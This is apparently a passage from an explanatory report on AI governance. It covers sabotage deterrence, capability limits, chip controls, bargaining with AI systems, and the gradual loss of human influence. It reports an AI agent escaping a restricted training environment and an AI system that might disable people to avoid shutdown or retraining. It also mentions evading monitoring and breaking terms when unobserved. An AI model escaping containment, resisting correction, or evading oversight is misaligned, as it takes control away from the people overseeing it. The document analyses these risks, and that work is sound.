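The threat depends on China knowing what American developers are doing. Delaney thinks it could find out, because American companies probably can't stop Chinese spies. But spying on a project doesn't reveal what the finished system will be able to do, and influential people in China seem more likely than Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make progress without huge data centres. Sabotage would then have no obvious target, so they expect deterrence to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

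It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A nuclear launch is a single event, whereas AI improves gradually, and a leader could add a little compute each month without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew nobody would shoot.

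Delaney also suggests that small attacks could show where the limits are before anyone resorts to large ones. This works less well if the attacks are secret. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for a saboteur. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the problem and carry on, without learning that it has passed a limit.

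An open attack is a clearer signal but could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI makes computer systems much harder to break into, missiles may be the only threat left, and a state might fire them at a data centre because of a false report. Delaney, however, expects Americans to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. China might also offer to limit its own AI in return, which would make it easier for an American president to back down.

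The case for sabotage is weaker if nuclear weapons would still deter a state that had superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a state might be able to track every submarine, find every mobile launcher, or build a missile defence that made retaliation impossible. Delaney counters that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If Delaney is right, China would have less to fear from American superintelligence and less reason to risk a war over it. Leaders would be most tempted to attack a data centre if they thought their nuclear deterrent was about to fail, which is also when a crisis would be most dangerous.

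A company cannot lawfully use this strategy, but it may depend on a data centre that somebody else wants to disable. The freight broker should ask its AI supplier whether the service could continue from another region, and keep a way of taking bookings without the service.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a gentler form of restraint in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and AI developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind. It says it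 paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and that the pause hurt it competitively.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he admitted that this helped competitors see where OpenAI stood. A commentator from METR quoted in the same piece was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than compute, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

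Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets feedback on the results.

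凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped it first, yet it scored only 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan also argues that developers could change their training in ways that worsened a model's perplexity without making it less capable. A limit on the first stage of training would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

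Arms control has had a similar problem. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number of battleships, and the countries that signed it began competing to build large cruisers instead. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to cheat on all of these at once, but more measures also leave more room to argue about whether somebody has crossed a limit.

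Even with a perfect measure, OpenAI's proposal would be incomplete because, as Constantin notes, it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without a penalty, it can work only if the developers are in a coordination game, where each prefers to comply if the others do, and even then each would need some assurance that the others will. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities suggests that inspectors should examine the models developers use internally as well as the ones they sell.

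A British proposal might supply some of this checking. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a sensible place to start, but its declarations do not bind its members. The compact is only a plan for negotiations so far, and neither a developer nor the freight broker should assume that it will restrain anybody next year.

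### Denying a rival the chips

Export controls don't require a rival's agreement. Chinese developers had been getting round US limits on chip sales by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

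The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). That would be a serious delay, but the forecast covers only one company and assumes that it finds no other supply.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader with a comfortable margin may feel able to pause, but a state that has fallen behind may keep racing to try to catch up. The delay from the controls therefore reduces the danger only if the leader spends the extra time on safety. If it uses the time to extend its lead, its rival has more reason to steal models or sabotage data centres.

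### Bargaining with AI systems

All these measures are aimed at people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider how people could make peace with AI systems that pursue their own goals. They argue that by default the two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma. People would want to switch off or retrain an AI system whose goals they disliked, and the system would have a reason to disable them first. The table uses illustrative numbers, with people's payoff first.

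| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 (with trade: 6, 6) | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein propose changing this by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI system could then sell its work and spend the proceeds on its own goals. If peaceful trade is worth 6 to each side and attacking a peaceful partner is worth 4, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

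They think a simple right not to be harmed would achieve little, because people could withdraw it whenever they became nervous and lose nothing. Trade gives both sides something to lose. It can also start with small deals, so that a broken promise does limited damage and the injured side can stop dealing.

But trade doesn't guarantee peace. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each side should still attack if it expects an attack. With these numbers, keeping the peace is the better choice for each side only if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other will do the same.

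That confidence may be hard to establish. Developers often test AI systems by putting them in invented situations, so a system has good reason to suspect that an offer of payment is another test. A government could also grant property rights and later confiscate the property. A developer that wants AI systems to believe its offers could keep a public record of the promises it has made to them and kept, and tell them truthfully when an offer is real.

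Unequal growth is a more serious problem. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that two states may fight even though both would prefer a peaceful bargain, because the one that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect the bargain later. An AI system that expects to be far more powerful in five years has the same difficulty, and people who foresee this may want to act while they still can.

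Comparative advantage means that even an AI system that is better than people at everything can gain by trading with them and leaving them the work where its advantage is smallest. Trading with people is therefore better for the system than ignoring them, but not necessarily better than taking their land and electricity.

Property rights could also make the imbalance worse. If AI systems owned 1 percent of all wealth and their holdings grew by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent, they would own half of all wealth in about 30 years without breaking any contracts. A tax or a limit on ownership could slow this, but it would also reduce what the AI systems gain from peace.

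A bargain also works only if the AI system still wants what it was promised when the other side delivers it. That is doubtful for current models. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made very different decisions about a nuclear strike in English and in Japanese. If a model's apparent goals depend on the language of the question, it isn't clear which goals a contract should serve. Developers also replace models within months, and nobody has settled whether a promise by one copy binds the others. More capable systems may have steadier goals, which would make them better at keeping agreements but more dangerous if an agreement failed.

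Even an AI system with stable goals and every reason to cooperate might not have learned how to do so. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers mostly train AI on fixed data and tests, which don't change in response to what the system does. They imagine competing AI agents that make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Every system does its job, but the evening ends with empty tables and hundreds of people unable to eat.

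This argument doesn't rest on an experiment, and it may underrate how much language models learn about bargaining from human writing. But the models in Payne's nuclear games never chose a concession, so it would be unwise to assume such models will find a peaceful bargain whenever one exists. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI systems against opponents that adapt. The freight broker can do this on a small scale by having its negotiating agent deal with the same carrier's agent fifty times in a simulation and checking whether the two settle into a profitable routine or end up refusing each other's offers.

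### Requirements and warning signs

| Approach | What it needs | Early signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage as a deterrent | Rivals can see each other's projects, believe the threats, and have ways to stop a project without starting a war | Developers hide or scatter their training, cyberattacks stop causing delays, or a government blames an ordinary fault on a rival |
| Capability limits | Measures that are hard to game, outside inspectors, and a cost for cheating | Models stay within the limit but keep improving on other tests, or a limit rises just before a developer would have crossed it |
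| Manchester Compact | American and Chinese participation, and inspectors with real access | Negotiators drop the independent checks, or members sign and then report no incidents |
| Chip controls | Few alternative suppliers, and enforcement in other countries | Chinese developers keep to their release schedules, or restricted chips turn up in unlicensed data centres |
| Bargaining with AI systems | Credible promises, lasting gains from trade, and stable goals | A system breaks terms when it seems unobserved, wants different things when the question is reworded, or needs less and less from people |

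Some of these approaches conflict. Delaney notes that anyone who favours deterrence by sabotage should not want AI developers to adopt the strictest security, because rivals need to be able to see and disrupt the developers' work. But weak security lets a rival steal a finished model, which would undo much of the effect of chip controls. Chip controls may also convince China that the United States is racing, making an agreement harder to reach.

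A government that can't decide among these approaches can still pay for better methods of verifying what a data centre is doing. Inspectors would need these methods to enforce a capability limit, and a state that could confirm its rival was complying would have less reason to attack.

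## Keeping human influence as AI does more of the work

Even if a country keeps its rivals in check and its AI systems obedient, its people could still lose influence over how they live. This could happen without any opponent, as each company and ministry hands over whatever work AI does better or more cheaply, until hardly anyone needs human labour. People could end up poor, or they could end up comfortable but powerless, which is harder to notice.

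### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage will always leave people some work, even if AI is better at everything, but it doesn't determine how much that work pays.

Suppose an AI system writes ten reports in an hour of compute, and a person writes one report an hour. If that hour of compute could earn $200 doing something else, each AI report costs $20 in lost earnings, so an employer will pay a person up to $20 an hour to write reports. If the compute could earn only $5 elsewhere, each AI report costs 50 cents, and the employer will pay the person at most 50 cents an hour. People and AI still trade in both cases, but 50 cents an hour is too little to live on at today's prices.

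In general, the ceiling on the hourly wage is V/k, where V is what an hour of compute could earn elsewhere and k is the number of hours of human work that hour replaces. Building more data centres tends to lower V, and better report-writing software raises k. The ceiling holds steady only if V rises as fast as k.

The economist Noah Smith expects V to keep rising. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026), he imagines an hour-long medical appointment that is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one. If the same compute would produce $2,000 of value in engineering, it should go to engineering, and the patient should see the human doctor. Smith argues that a society made rich by AI will keep finding more valuable uses for it, so there will always be a better use for the compute.

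Smith accepts that this works only if something limits AI without limiting people. A shortage of chips would do that, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed once the city land and human care they required were worth more in other uses. Similarly, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until many people could not afford food. Smith thinks most governments would prevent this, and favours some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres may use.

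### Growth that no longer needs workers

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out where V would end up, assuming that developers achieve AGI and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo defines AGI as software that can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough compute.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Food and energy production are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning growth can continue even if the amount of that work stays fixed. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

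In the model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so any bottleneck left entirely to people would hold back everything else, even if people had a comparative advantage in it.

From then on, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

A × (Q + H),

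where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replicate everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A settles at a fixed level, so adding compute makes the economy larger without making anyone's hour more valuable. Labour's share of national income can be no more than H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows.

The ceiling on labour's share could take a while to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. Compute would have to grow 80,000-fold, which is a little over 16 doublings, before the ceiling fell to one half. It would fall sooner if AI could do the same job with much less compute than a brain uses, as a calculator does with arithmetic.

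The outlook for wages is better when AI also does scientific research. New technology then raises the value of everything, including human work, so V keeps rising as Smith expects. But output grows faster than wages, and labour's share still goes to zero.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. However, Restrepo concedes that the zone might have to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land. The baseline is also an economy with no compute at all, whereas computers already make today's workers more productive. So the proof doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages, and a high total would not help people whose own skills had lost their value.

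Restrepo claims that much of today's work "may never be automated". Fortune (2026) presented the paper as making a stronger argument, that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. In Restrepo's model, a job stays human because people will do it for less than the compute would cost, so the jobs that survive won't necessarily pay well.

### How wages could fall on the way

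Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, point out that Restrepo's main results concern a world with AGI and abundant computing resources. On the way there, Restrepo expects total wages to rise smoothly if compute is the main limit. If better software is the main limit, wages can drop suddenly when a new system takes over a worker's last remaining task.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate how wages change as AI automates more tasks. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that those needing the least are automated first. Automation lowers wages by pushing workers into the tasks that remain, while investment in machines raises wages by making those tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which happens faster.

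| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise almost as fast as output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
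| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, then slow progress on the rest | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

With the published settings, the wage after a collapse is about 36 percent of the starting wage, even though the economy in the 20-year scenario goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. That wage is exactly what people in the model would earn without machines, so Restrepo's proof and Korinek and Suh's collapse can both be correct.

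These are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 5 and 20 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, and small changes to the model change the results a lot. If scarce minerals account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. If AI also speeds up research, wages can recover from a collapse.

The best reason to hope that wages will hold up is that some tasks may always be too hard to automate. Korinek and Suh show that wages can rise for ever if enough such tasks remain. But they point out that the brain has finite computing power, which suggests that human tasks cannot be endlessly complex.

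People may also prefer to be served by other people. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, that society keeps human even when machines could do them. Wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs. But leaving verdicts to people would be hard to justify if AI judges became demonstrably fairer. Restrepo doubts that parents would refuse a better AI doctor for a sick child just because it lacked a human touch. The preference is probably safer in sport and live music, where much of the appeal is watching a person perform, but those fields employ few people today.

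Shortages of chips and electricity could slow this down. Smith cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Expensive chips keep V high, which protects wages while the shortage lasts. An electricity shortage is less certain to help because it also raises people's bills.

Stable employment doesn't show that a job is safe. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models an organisation that minimises its costs by giving each task entirely to the cheapest worker, human or AI, after allowing for the risk of errors. Suppose it costs the freight broker $6 to have a person check a customs form. If an AI check costs $6.10, people do all the checks, but once the price falls to $5.90, they do none. The paper doesn't model wages, and in practice people might keep the work by accepting lower pay. Banerjee and colleagues note that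 a rule requiring a minimum human share would also keep people involved.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

A country made rich enough by AI could support everyone, whatever happens to wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) asks why it would keep doing so. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function.

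Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that depended on educated workers and willing recruits had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies and keeps order with machines would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

Humans could lose influence without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of those profits lobbying against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle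 to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

The nearest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of relative disempowerment because most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. Norway also has a great deal of oil but was an established democracy before finding it, which suggests that institutions built early can survive a change in the government's source of income. This supports the paper's advice to act soon.

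Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. In the past, people have organised against technologies, regulated them, or declined to use them. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people react to what they expect, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank.

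Jedlička is probably right that people would not lose influence smoothly. But they could resist and still lose, and their means of resistance may weaken as AI improves. A general strike, for example, works when the strikers run the ports and power stations. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the next few years, while employers and governments still need people.

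*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute the income from it. The example of pensioners supports this view, since most no longer work but governments still compete for their votes. However, pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves, so their example doesn't show that people would keep their influence if hardly anyone worked.

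People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the AI leads those teams to produce things that people alone would not have chosen, and the teams win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from human values.

### Dependence on one company

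Even if humans keep control of AI, a few people might hold nearly all of that control. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the need for AI to defend against AI. Software developers already need it to find and fix security flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to detect AI-assisted fraud, and armies may need it to face other armies' AI.

This dependence would be less dangerous if buyers could always choose among several equally good suppliers. The leading developers are now only a few months apart, but if AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Cotra thinks the leader's AI might then be so far ahead that only the same company's AI could defend against it. If the company had trained that AI to obey its chief executive, a government that used it for defence would be relying on something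 like foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

The scenario depends on very fast acceleration, and evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is still mixed. One reader thought it more likely that a government would take over the AI companies. That would move concentrated power from a chief executive to a president or prime minister, who already controls an army.

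Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would need to check that companies follow both rules.

The first rule would make a secret lead harder to build, but a strict version would be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses of December 2026 while testing unreleased models, and a strict rule would have required them to sell such models to anyone, including criminals. Giving governments and independent security researchers access first would reduce that danger. The second rule seems easier to defend, but it helps only if the law itself limits what a government may ask of an AI system.

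### Ownership, rights and the ability to do without AI

If most income goes to whoever owns compute, the public could own some of that compute. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. This would solve much of the income problem, but influence is harder to preserve. Suppose a public fund owns 20 percent of a country's compute and pays out everything it earns, while the country's total compute grows by 18 percent a year. After ten years the fund owns only about 4 percent. People still receive their payments, but they have much less say in how the compute is used. To keep its share, the fund would have to reinvest enough to grow as fast as the total.

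Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's parallel with England's landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces property rights.

Legal rights to an income, health care and a vote can protect people without jobs, if those rights don't depend on having worked. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state pays everybody's income, it gains economic power over its citizens at the same time as they lose their economic power over the state. Writing the payments into the constitution and having an independent fund pay them automatically could make it harder for a government to threaten to withhold them.

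Courts and police would still have to enforce those rights, so it matters who works there. Keeping judges, soldiers and police officers human could do a lot for human influence, because their refusal can stop an unlawful order, though there are too few of them for this to do much for average wages. A government that wants to protect some jobs from automation should probably start with theirs.

Governments could also slow automation itself. Korinek and Suh calculate what would happen if a government did this to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year scenario, the government would start slowing automation around year 14, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had. Companies and voters would have more and more reason to abandon the policy, especially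 if other countries had not adopted it. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, and effective limits would need international agreement.

An organisation can protect its own ability to change course while giving up less. The freight broker could work without AI for one day every quarter. The six people it had moved out of quoting would return to their old jobs for the day, and the broker would handle 60 shipments instead of 120. Over a year of 250 working days, it would lose 240 shipments out of 30,000, or 0.8 percent. If the staff could no longer manage 60, the broker would find out on a day it chose rather than during a failure.

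*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to organise these measures. It takes existing AI as given and describes three stages at which society can reduce the harm from it. Avoidance makes a risky use less common, defence stops the use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. One of the paper's examples is the loss of control to AI decision-makers. The table applies these stages to the broker and to a state.

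| Stage | What the broker can do | What only a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Keep decisions such as dismissing staff or dropping customers with people | Ban AI from certain high-stakes roles until it has passed trials |
| Defence | Train staff to question the AI, and protect those who report problems | Require human control of weapons, set rules for audits, and protect whistleblowers by law |
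| Remedy | Return to manual work or switch to another supplier | Remove a harmful AI system from a powerful role, much as regulators break up monopolies, and compensate those it harmed |

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and measuring whether the responses work. They admit that society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. AI leaves less time, and some losses may be permanent. The remedies also assume that somebody can still remove an AI system that performs badly, and gradual disempowerment would take away that power. Avoidance and defence therefore matter more here than against a danger that leaves institutions intact.

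### What to watch

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. Some of the indicators below are theirs, and others follow from the arguments above.

| Indicator | Worrying change | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | A lasting fall from its usual level, which in the United States is about 60 percent | People may be receiving more income from shares or a public fund |
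| Share of tax revenue that comes from people's wages and spending | A steady fall | A strong democracy may cope with it, as Norway's has |
| Money that AI systems spend without human approval | Growth that outpaces audits | Approval may be only a formality |
| Laws and official decisions that people can explain without AI | A falling proportion | Much law was hard to understand before AI |
| Police and military operations that people could stop by refusing to take part | A falling proportion | Officers may have the right to refuse but not dare to use it |
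| Results of working without AI for a day | Lower output at each trial | Staff may prepare specially for a trial they know about |

The most direct test of human influence is whether people can still reverse a decision to use AI. The broker could count how often its managers withdrew a task from an AI system in the past year, and check whether each change lasted. A count of zero may only mean that the systems worked well. But if managers tried to withdraw a task and gave up because no person could do the work, the broker has already lost some control.

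Nobody knows how far these indicators can fall before people lose the ability to recover, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question. Even so, a legislature could pass a law now that automatically raises a tax on compute if labour's share of income stays below 50 percent for two years, and puts the proceeds in a public fund. AI companies have less reason to fight a tax that may never take effect, and the voters who want it still have jobs, so they can strike.
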